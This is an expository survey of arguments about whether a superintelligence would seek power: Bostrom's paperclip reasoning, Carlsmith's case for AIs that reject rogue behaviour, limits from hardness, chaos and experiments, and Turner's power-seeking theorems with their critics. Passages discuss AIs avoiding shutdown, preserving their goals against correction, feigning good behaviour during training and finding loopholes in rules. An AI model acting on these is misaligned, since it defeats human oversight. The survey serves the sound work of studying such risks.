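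The engineer Eric Drexler proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which superhuman ability comes from many systems with narrow tasks rather than from a single powerful agent. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others might develop new services. Each would have limited time and computing power. Together they could do much of what people want from a superintelligence, without any one of them having a goal for the world as a whole. But customers may prefer to hand over an entire project rather than assemble the services themselves, which would give companies a reason to build agents.

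### Bostrom's million paperclips

Bostrom also applies his reasoning about the 32 paperclips to a minimum target. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make at least a million paperclips, and it appears to have made them. Bostrom, as quoted by IEET, argues that a sensible agent would never assign "exactly zero probability" to having failed, so it would keep making paperclips. It might also build a huge computer to search for mistakes it had overlooked.

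Suppose that success is worth 1,000 units of value to the agent, and that each round of checking removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

| Confidence before checking | Confidence afterwards | Gain in expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.09 |

Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure it has succeeded at its task, and each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. If it cares only about the probability of success, it will use whatever resources it takes to reach 99.9 per cent, then 99.99 per cent, and so on. If each check also uses up something it values as much as half a percentage point of probability, it will check once, for a gain of 0.9 points, and then stop, because the next check would gain only 0.09. If it accepts 99 per cent as good enough, it won't check again at all.

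As with the 32 paperclips, Bostrom's reply therefore holds only if the agent has no better use for the resources and doesn't care what it destroys to get them. A finite target, unlike an open-ended goal, also limits how much the agent can gain by going on. Once the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of having met its target, all further checking could gain it at most 1 unit. If it valued leaving people alone at 2 units, it would never harm them to be surer of its paperclips.

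According to IEET, Bostrom also rejects a confidence threshold, such as 95 per cent, as a solution. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success might still choose a strange and destructive one. For example, if building an ordinary factory and building a second AI with orders to make as many paperclips as possible each had a 97 per cent chance of success, a pure satisficer would accept either plan. IEET's commentator admits that he doesn't know what to make of possibilities this remote. But the objection shows that a threshold must be combined with something else, such as a rule against certain means or a preference for plans with small side effects.

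### Motives that nobody needs to optimise hard

Carlsmith thinks safety depends more on which actions an AI will reject than on which long-term outcomes it wants. He concedes to Yudkowsky and Soares that a system that optimises a slightly wrong long-term goal hard enough will produce a world of almost no value to people, and that AIs built with current methods will probably have somewhat alien motives. He concludes that developers shouldn't use those methods to build an AI that they would trust to optimise the whole future. He thinks they should instead build AIs that follow instructions and reject what he calls rogue behaviour, which includes resisting shutdown and taking over the world.

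Carlsmith expects an AI that rules out dishonest actions to leave more room for error than one that searches for the most honest action. He compares the difference to two tasks involving pictures of cats. A classifier can have a rather inhuman concept of a cat and still label nearly every new photograph correctly. If it searched for the most cat-like image possible, a small flaw in the concept might matter much more, because the search could lead straight to an image that the concept wrongly rates as very cat-like. Carlsmith thinks rejecting dishonest actions is more like labelling photographs, since an honest person rules out the dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons. An AI with a slightly different concept of honesty could rule out the same actions in every dangerous situation it actually met.

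In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on limited motives because an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, which makes the whole mixture impossible to satisfy. Carlsmith answers that an AI might not have many preferences, since it could care only about something like reward. Even if one of its preferences were open-ended, the others could outweigh it, because the AI might dislike the means it would have to use or fear what would happen if it failed. A single open-ended preference would be decisive only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI.

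That condition is much more plausible for a superintelligence than for the moderately capable systems Carlsmith mainly has in mind, which he hopes can help people make the next generation safe. An AI with many ways to take over might also find one that its rules don't forbid, a problem called the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If its rules forbid lying, it could look for a takeover plan that involves no lies. Making the rules absolute could leave the AI too cautious to be useful, so Carlsmith would give them finite weight. A large enough prize might then outweigh them. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power.

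### Competition and self-modification

Even if developers can build AIs with limits, competition may push them to build AIs without any. Companies will want AIs that pursue results over years, and an agent that refuses to break the law will find it harder to make money where lawbreaking would go unpunished. Carlsmith takes this pressure more seriously than the worry that open-ended goals will arise by accident. But he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about distant galaxies for the rest of time. He also distinguishes between an AI that works towards a long-term result because its instructions require it and one that wants the result for its own sake. Many useful jobs, such as monitoring other AIs, may not need a long-term goal.

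Even if few AIs had open-ended goals, competition could leave those few with most of the resources. Imagine ten AIs with one unit of resources each. Nine are content with that, and the tenth doubles its holdings every year. After ten years it has 1,024 units out of 1,033, or more than 99 per cent. This assumes that it can find resources to take and that nobody stops it, although the other nine AIs and people would have good reason to try.

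Carlsmith is less impressed by theoretical arguments that pressure for consistency will turn capable agents into single-minded maximisers. An agent with a rule against lying can have consistent preferences at every moment, even if no single unchanging goal explains its choices over time. If it does lose something by being inconsistent, the size of the loss matters. He remarks that people who want to succeed often gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

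A limit on an AI's goals must also survive the AI's attempts to improve itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises the worry that a satisficer that has not yet reached its target could rewrite itself as a maximiser, which would be at least as likely to reach it. "Want" is too strong, because rewriting itself would be one acceptable plan among others, and a satisficer that had already reached its target would gain nothing by the change.

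Omohundro's argument that agents protect their final goals also applies to limited goals. If an agent wants a million paperclips and a quiet world, it has a reason not to become something that would disturb the quiet. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might delete part of its goal if that part used a lot of memory and was very unlikely ever to affect a decision. A safeguard for a rare emergency could be such a part.

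*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the idea that rational agents must preserve their goals. It argues that a rational agent has to take the necessary means to the goals it has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal isn't failing to do that. If this is right, a superintelligence has less reason to resist people who want to correct a harmful goal, but also less reason to keep a harmless one. One objection in the paper's LessWrong discussion is that developers will probably build AIs that judge all later outcomes by the values they have now, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for very useful AIs that aren't. Such AIs would have a reason to keep their current values.

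Rules about actions are more vulnerable to self-modification than final goals are. An agent that checks only whether its present action is a lie could delete its rule against lying, because the deletion is not a lie. It could also build another agent to lie on its behalf. To prevent this, its designers would have to foresee and forbid both actions, or give the agent a more general wish to stay under human control.

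### Which kind of necessity survives

Not every possible superintelligence would take resources without limit. However capable it is, an agent that prefers to shut down immediately or to complete a finite task with few side effects would not. A satisficer whose only goal is to reach a threshold is a poor counterexample, because it might use unlimited resources to reach it.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that developers will, by default, miss any safe designs, so showing that such designs are possible does not refute their prediction. A critic would need evidence that training tends to produce agents with limited wants, and that those limits hold when an agent could take over with little effort or risk. Thorstad's objections weaken the support for the prediction, and Carlsmith gives reasons to think that developers have more room for error than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. Neither shows that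 a superintelligence would have such limits.

These arguments also don't refute the claim that displacement is likely enough to matter. Carlsmith thinks safe systems are feasible, but he would still want to move quickly away from any arrangement in which people's safety depended on the restraint of AIs smarter than them.

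## The case that hard limits rule out the feared superintelligence

An AI's restraint matters only if the AI is so capable that people would depend on that restraint. Some critics doubt that any AI will become that capable, because mathematics, physics and the pace of the outside world limit every reasoner, whatever its goals. They argue that many useful problems quickly come to need too much computation as they get larger, that self-improvement eventually stops, that much of the world is unpredictable, and that new knowledge has to wait for experiments.

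### Problems that grow too fast for any reasoner

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, thinks "intelligence" is the wrong word to use in arguments about superintelligence. Nobody can prove a theorem about it, he writes in Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, but the hardness of a problem has an exact meaning and applies to every method of solving it, including methods nobody has thought of yet. His examples of NP-hard problems include planning a round trip, like the delivery van's, and packing a bag with the most valuable load it can carry. Like most specialists, Adams believes that such problems have no fast exact method, and he concludes that they limit an AI just as they limit people. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to scheduling, optimal planning and simulation, which any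 superintelligence would have to do.

Suppose a computer can just about handle a problem of size 100, and its owner then gets far more computing power. The largest size it can handle depends on how the work grows:

| Growth of the work | With a million times more computing | With a trillion times more computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 100,000 | 100 million |
| n⁷ | about 720 | about 5,200 |
| 2ⁿ | about 120 | about 140 |

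Walsh (2016) remarks in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponential improvements cannot overcome computational complexity. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with each added item, computers that double in power every two years can handle only one more item every two years. A million times more computing power would add only 20 items. If the work instead grows as the seventh power of the problem's size, the same increase allows a problem about seven times larger.

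In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (February 2014), the science fiction writer Ramez Naam points out that simulating molecules on computers was still hard. Chemists had been doing it since the 1950s, and a dollar now bought trillions of times more computing than it had then. But an exact simulation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is intractable for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. The fastest approximations need work that grows with the square of the problem's size, but they are also the least accurate, so an AI that relied on them to design its own improvements might quickly get a wrong answer.

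Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, notes that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and infers that, at least for now, people who work on such problems "need never fear for lack of work" (quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*). He sees intelligence as a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, so he expects machines to master some and leave a growing number to people. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in exactly the sense Myhrvold has in mind, and programs already played both at superhuman levels when Myhrvold wrote this. A problem that no computer can solve may also be one that no person can solve, in which case it gives people no advantage. An AI model has also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, according to Noahpinion's *What will more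 intelligence actually do for us?*.

Adams also suggests using hardness to keep people safe. Encryption works because anyone without the key would have to solve a hard problem to read the message, and he suggests building similar obstacles around AI. This may be the best use of hardness as a barrier, because a nearly correct key is usually as useless as a wrong one, so a good approximation wouldn't help. Adams admits that he can't turn AI safety as a whole into cryptography. An AI could also get around encryption without breaking it. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them.

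It takes several more steps to get from these theorems to a harmless AI. Gwern, who rejects the argument, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

- Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are hard in the technical sense, so agents can solve only small instances of them.
- The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.
- Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
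- Those rewards stay small in the long run, even when there are many AIs.

Complexity theory supports at most the first two steps. The last two are claims about the world. For example, a delivery company that plans its routes 2 per cent better than its rivals might earn 2 per cent more, or it might drive them out of business.

The usual reply is that heuristics often solve hard problems well enough. Walsh grants this but says that heuristics also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions to some classes of problem. He doesn't show that gaining power over people belongs to one of these classes.

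### Why self-improvement might run out

Naam's second argument is about Good's intelligence explosion. In a 1993 essay, the writer Vernor Vinge imagined each machine designing a better one in less time than its own design had taken. Naam asked what would happen if the work of designing intelligence grew as n², as it does for the fastest approximations in chemistry.

In the original version of his post, which Gwern quotes, Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI "only 70% as intelligent as itself". If the work of designing an AI grows as the square of its intelligence, twice the work produces only √2, or about 1.41, times the intelligence. Naam divided 1.41 by the AI's own level of 2, which gives about 0.7. Repeating the calculation gives levels of 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on, which approach the team's own level of 1.

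This figure can't be right, because the team at level 1 had already built an AI at level 2, and a better designer should do at least as well. As Gwern points out, the AI could copy itself. Naam's updated post drops the figure and instead makes the successor 40 per cent more intelligent than the AI that designed it, and the next AI only 19 per cent more intelligent than that successor.

To see where these numbers come from, let the team have intelligence 1 and the first AI intelligence 2. Under the n² rule, a designer of intelligence C can then build a successor of intelligence 2√C:

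| Designer or AI | Intelligence | Gain over its designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human team | 1 | |
| First AI | 2 | 100% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 41% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 19% |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 9% |
| Fifth AI | 3.83 | 4% |

The sequence approaches 4 but never passes it, because an AI with intelligence 4 could only build one with intelligence 2√4 = 4. Self-improvement can therefore at most double the first AI's intelligence.

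In a follow-up post, Naam used a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, to test other rates of difficulty. He concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence prevents a runaway. But the ceiling on intelligence depends heavily on the rate. With the same starting point, it is 2.8 if the work grows as the cube of intelligence, 8 if it grows as the power 1.5, and 2,048 if it grows as the power 1.1. Naam offers n² only as an analogy, and the difficulty of chemistry doesn't show which power applies to designing minds. In a rebuttal from the same month, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from values that nobody knows precisely enough to settle the answer.

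Even a ceiling of 4 is not very reassuring, because an AI at that level would be four times as good at AI research as the entire team that built it. Gwern similarly argues that an intelligence explosion that passes the human level matters even if it eventually stops. The calculation also gives every designer the same amount of computing power. If the AI at 4 obtained four times as much, and this allowed it to do four times as much design work, it could build a successor at 8.

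Naam also cites companies, which he regards as having far more than human intelligence. Intel used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then helped it design the next generation. This loop produced no sudden takeoff, and the time for each doubling stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, which is much faster than the n² calculation allows. The example is therefore better evidence against a sudden explosion than for an early ceiling, though Intel could also keep adding people and money.

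Walsh, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion about diminishing returns in 2016. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, he writes, a system will never more than double its intelligence. For example, if it starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, it approaches 2. Larger early gains would raise the limit. Walsh thinks AI research has often followed this pattern, with easy gains at first and great difficulty later. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance. An AI could then keep improving while its task got harder even faster.

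Walsh also makes two arguments about how an intelligence explosion would start. He sees no reason why human intelligence should be a threshold beyond which improvement speeds up. He also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that had not improved the deep-learning algorithms themselves, which human researchers still had to improve.

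That last argument has weakened over time. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. He now argues that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Both sides now accept that returns diminish but disagree about how fast.

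### Systems that nobody can predict

An AI trying to take over the world would have to deal with people, markets and the weather. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, but helps much less with societies, markets and ecosystems. Their behavior depends partly on chance, on many parts that affect one another, and on information that nobody has. For example, crime statistics may show roughly when and where crimes are likely, but not who will commit which crime at what moment, because nobody has a record of everyone's changing feelings and circumstances.

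Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, set another limit. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add only 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise only 40. Thinking harder about the same measurements wouldn't help because, as Raye points out, the forecaster lacks data, and past a certain point no instrument could supply it.

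The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), describes a limit on prediction that applies even with perfect data. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead without working through every day in between. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut. The only way to find out what it will do after a million steps is to work through all of them. Raye thinks that turbulence, ecology and history are all irreducible. In a podcast interview that Shapira discusses in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, the investor Martin Casado goes further and says that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe."

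These limits make complete prediction impossible, but many plans don't require it. A cook can't predict where each bubble will form in a pan of water but knows that the water will boil. An agent can also make its surroundings more predictable. Gwern's example is a warehouse whose owners mark the floor so that robots can always determine their location. People trying to stop a superintelligence would face the same uncertainty and be less able to cope with it.

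Heylighen also argues against the single-minded maximiser that Bostrom and Omohundro fear. He imagines an AI that wants to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and every person alive, and all the ways its precautions might interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possible actions matter to a decision. Heylighen says that a computer made from all the particles in the universe could not search all the options even for the best 500-word reply. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

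Language models write 500-word replies anyway. Heylighen argues that they can do this because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and that they absorbed human values along with this sense of what is relevant. He therefore rejects orthogonality for such systems. In his view, an AI that cared only about paperclips and set aside everything else it had learned would face the impossible search again.

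Heylighen gives a reason to expect language models to start with some human values, but he does not show that an AI would lose its judgement if it stopped sharing them. If it did, an AI could not pursue an inhuman goal with enormous ability, as people fear. But knowing what is relevant to a goal doesn't require good values. A Go program learns to ignore nearly all the available moves without learning any morality.

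In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use complexity to argue for a more general impossibility. They say human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. They conclude that a machine can't equal human intelligence. Even if the brain is impossible to model, their conclusion follows only if modeling the brain is the only way to match what it does. Chess programs play better than any person without simulating a grandmaster's brain. A commenter on the book at Astral Codex Ten doubted that machines would need to match people to rule them, citing the power of Facebook and Twitter.

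### Knowledge that has to wait for experiments

In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the term "thinkism" for the idea that a smarter-than-human AI could rapidly transform the world by thinking faster. He argued that thinkism doesn't work. Walsh makes a related point, adapting an example from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. People also need years of experience and training to become intelligent, and Walsh doubts that faster processors alone could replace that experience and training.

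Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent on thinking and six on experiments. A system that thinks a thousand times as fast as people cuts the four years to about a day and a half, but the project still takes six years. Unless the system also changes the experiments, it can't finish even twice as fast as people would, however fast it thinks. Some experiments can't be sped up by any amount of thought. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes at least five years.

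Thinking can't always replace an experiment, even with unlimited time. People who take a certain vitamin may be healthier because the vitamin works, or because healthy people are more likely to buy vitamins. Both explanations can fit the same records, however many there are. Giving the vitamin to people chosen at random would show which is right. Raye draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that observational data alone cannot distinguish certain causal structures. Even a superintelligence with all the data humanity has ever collected would eventually have to run experiments.

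Heylighen thinks self-improvement is limited for the same reason. Language models advanced quickly because they absorbed knowledge that billions of people had built up over thousands of years by observing and testing the world. Now that the models have absorbed most of it, he expects further training on the same material to add less. An AI might rewrite its own code to run more efficiently, but improving itself would not give it facts about the world that its data lacked.

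A better thinker could still learn faster, because it could choose better experiments. If the drug's developers needed only a third as many consecutive experiments, the six years would become two. Many copies of an AI could also run different experiments at once. Raye accepts that sharper reasoning leads to better experiments, which produce better data to reason about. Heylighen himself says that neural networks might find patterns in existing data that people have missed, such as the molecular causes of some cancers. So the need for experiments limits progress most where each experiment is slow and depends on the result of the last.

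How much this protects people also depends on what a takeover would require. Inventing a new technology might take years of laboratory work, but breaking into computers, persuading people or earning money might need little new science. An AI could practise these skills in the real world and see the results quickly.

Heylighen believes that no independent AI could gather the knowledge it needed on its own, and that people using instruments and robots would supply much of it. Even an AI that didn't care about people would then have a reason to keep them around. But that reason would last only until robots could do the work better, and the same is true of keeping mechanics to repair its machines.

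### Impossible, or only slower and weaker

Landgrebe and Smith say that machines will never equal human intelligence. Casado seems to go almost as far. Shapira, who disagrees with him, takes him to mean that superintelligence is impossible because simulating even parts of our universe takes too much computation. If either view is correct, no system could ever reshape the world against people's wishes by outthinking them, and the argument for displacement fails at its first step.

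The others claim less. Naam is sure that digital minds are possible and says that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents them, but he denies that there will be a sudden explosion. Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, though without runaway growth. He thinks intelligence may have a natural limit, but sees no reason to think that the limit is either close to human intelligence or far above it. Raye rules out omniscience but still expects that a superintelligence could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge" with the computers already on Earth. Adams comes closer to Casado, writing that there are no gods even in the world of pure computation. However, an AI could fall far short of a god and still be too powerful for people to control.

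Slowing a superintelligence is also different from weakening it. Noahpinion's essay describes a disagreement in 2026 about why very capable AI had changed everyday life so little. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance, while others suspect that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. A bottleneck delays an AI until someone, possibly the AI itself, removes it. Diminishing returns would remain, although they reduce the value of each further gain without necessarily setting a maximum. To make people safe, diminishing returns would have to set in before an AI could overpower humanity, and none of the theorems about hard problems or chaos shows where that point is.

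Delay could still help people a great deal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, updating an AI's goal, works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to notice what is going wrong. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion assumes an agent with no serious rivals, but an AI that improved over decades would give other AIs, companies and governments more time to keep up. Noah Smith, who published Naam's 2026 essay on his blog, doubts the delay would be long. He expects AI in 2040 to look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion comes first.

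## Do most possible goals favour acquiring power?

Omohundro and Bostrom both claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources, but neither counted how many goals do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model covers only one goal at a time. The number of goals with this effect matters because nobody knows what a future superintelligence will want. If nearly all goals led to the same behaviour, people could predict it without knowing the goal.

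In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues present what they call the first formal theory of how optimal agents tend to behave across different goals.

### A robot with four possible endings

The theory uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and these numbers represent the agent's goal. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with a rate close to 1 is patient. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward after discounting.

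Imagine a robot in a corridor that can either switch itself off permanently or go into a hall with doors to a red, a green and a blue room. Once it enters a room, it stays there, so it has four possible end states. Suppose the reward of every state is drawn at random in the same way, and the robot is so patient that only its end state matters. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four. The other three times, the robot goes into the hall, even though it was never given a goal of surviving, because three of the four end states can only be reached that way.

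An impatient robot behaves differently. If it cares only about the next state, it compares being off with being in the hall, and switches itself off in half of cases. If the discount rate is 0.5 and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it switches itself off in 37.5 per cent of cases.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power an agent has in a state, they work out the most reward it could earn from there under each possible reward function, and take the average. They leave out the reward for the state itself, because the agent is already there and can't influence it. Written out, this is

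power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where γ is the discount rate, *R*(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the most the agent can earn in total if it starts there. The fraction at the front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of ½, the average of a single random reward. A robot in the hall can pick the best of three rooms, and the best of three random rewards averages ¾. In general, a choice among *n* end states gives a power of *n*/(*n* + 1):

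| End states to choose from | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 97 | 0.99 |

More options always give more power here, but each extra option soon adds very little. Going from one end state to three adds 0.25, and all further options together add at most another 0.25. An agent like this would give up only a little to go from 97 options to a million. Extra options would stay valuable for longer if a few end states were worth vastly more than the rest.

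### What "most" means in the theorems

Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, so their theorems don't require the rewards to be set by chance. "Most goals" therefore means most of the reassigned versions of any given goal. If the robot's four end states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. The same method applies if the designer wanted the robot to switch itself off and gave shutdown a reward of 10 and each room 0. The 10 could go to any of the four end states, and the robot avoids shutdown in three of these four versions.

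Suppose one action leads to a set of options, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first. It is a copy if swapping the names of some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. If a goal, expressed as a reward function, makes the smaller set the best choice, swapping the state names in it gives a goal that makes the larger set the best choice. Each goal that favours the smaller set can therefore be matched with a different goal that favours the larger one, and some goals that favour the larger set may be left unmatched. Under certain conditions, the larger set is best for at least as many of the goals produced by these swaps as the smaller set is.

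Turner and colleagues prove one version of this for every discount rate, but it applies only when the two sets match closely, which happens in few environments. Their version for very patient agents compares only the end states, or the loops of states in which an agent could stay forever. It covers many more cases, including the video game *Pac-Man*. A player who walks into a ghost goes straight to a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. So for most reward functions, a patient player does best by staying alive, even though most of those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

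Keeping options open isn't always dangerous. Turner and colleagues expect that an optimal agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because that would reduce its options. Their proofs don't cover taking things from people, but they conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". They acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when or why agents that seek power would disempower others.

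### Agents that are trained, or far from optimal

No real agent is perfectly optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to agents that choose in many other ways, including at random. The way of choosing must be retargetable, which roughly means that changing the agent's settings, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. A rule that always picks the first option on a list, whatever the goal, is not retargetable.

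In the corridor, a robot that settles for any end state with a reward of at least 0.6, and picks among those at random, also ends up switched off one time in four. Satisficing therefore doesn't remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. But a robot that picks blindly among all four end states is switched off just as often, so the tendency comes from the number of end states and not from the robot's intelligence.

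In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) explains that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake. With nine rooms instead of three, shutdown would be best only one time in ten. Turner also predicts, but does not prove, that most possible goals would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

Developers don't choose an AI's goal at random, so a more important question is whether the results apply after training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. For the AI in CoinRun, these included collecting the coin and running to the end of the level. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent that has learned one of the consistent goals will probably avoid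 shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

On this argument, training leaves open how the agent values states it has never encountered. If the off state and the three rooms are all new to the robot, and its training doesn't affect how it values them, the chance that it values shutdown most is again one in four. But this assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit what the agent was trained on. A system that has stopped when told to in a thousand training situations may well stop in the next one too, even though countless other goals fit those situations.

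### Dreamland, and other objections to counting

Thorstad doesn't dispute the theorems, but he argues that they support a different claim from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is the claim defenders need. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, a result about shutdown is a reason to doubt that people could simply switch it off, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try in the first place. The definition of power doesn't explain this either, because an agent that wanted to save the whales would also want to be in a good position to save them.

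The gap is smaller if people might try to switch the agent off, because they would then be an obstacle to an agent that wanted to stay on. But the agent could respond by hiding a copy of itself, persuading people to leave it running, or seizing control of the world. Counting the goals that favour staying on doesn't show which of these it would choose.

Thorstad also objects that the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose the off switch sends the robot to Dreamland, his name for a large network of states in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The robot can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. Dreamland can be any size. If it has 97 states, the robot has 100 possible end states, and the same counting that favoured the rooms three times in four favours Dreamland 97 times in 100.

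Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive responses. They could accept the result, in which case developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value all 97 states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second response, but it abandons the appeal to the number of states, because if it doesn't matter that Dreamland has 97, it shouldn't matter that shutdown has only one.

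The odds that Dreamland is best for the robot depend on which differences the robot cares about. If it gives all 97 Dreamland states the same random reward, Dreamland is best only 25 per cent of the time. If the three rooms differ only in colour and the robot is also indifferent to colour, the figure rises to 50 per cent. The prediction therefore requires facts about the agent's goal, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

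Defenders have a better reply than either of Thorstad's. Most goals favour Dreamland only because the robot has to make a permanent choice now. If it could stay outside and enter Dreamland later, it would keep access to both the 97 states and the three rooms, and a very patient robot would lose almost nothing by waiting. An off switch usually still works the next day, so an agent that cared little about delay would have a reason to put off shutdown, although not necessarily to resist it by force.

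Thorstad's most general objection is that relabelled goals are weak evidence about a real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are also possible, helping her is best in only a quarter of the relabellings, the same proportion as shutdown in the corridor. But adding these crimes to the list doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligence could likewise reliably conclude that switching itself off would be better than disempowering humanity.

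Machine learning supports the objection that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce. Countless rules would label every photograph in a training set correctly and get nearly every new one wrong. Trained classifiers still label most new photographs correctly, because training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit the training set. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that some relabelled goals may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but they suspect that goals without harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is sympathetic to the theorems but treats them as describing "generic tendencies across goal-space", not facts about any particular agent.

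A defender could instead argue, without counting possible goals, that training makes dangerous goals more likely. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an AI with a harmful goal would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, so training would reinforce the harmful goal. Whether this happens depends on how training works, so we need evidence about trained systems to find out.

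### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be random, and asks what would follow. He calls the agent Sia. Her desires assign a number to every complete way the world could go. No world is more likely than another to satisfy her, and how much she values one world is independent of how much she values any other.

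For any two plans, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other. If her only options are to seize the Earth or learn to garden, she is equally likely to choose either. When she has more options, or makes several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act whose result is certain has the value of a single world, which may be extremely good or extremely bad, while an act that could lead to a hundred different worlds has an average of their values, which is rarely extreme. The best of several options is often an extreme one, so predictable acts have an advantage. The advantage can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

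She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes. If she keeps her present desires, she will pick the prize she now prefers, which gives her the better of two possible worlds. If she changes them, her future self will take the first prize regardless, which gives her a third world. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be the best, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow agrees with Bostrom on this point.

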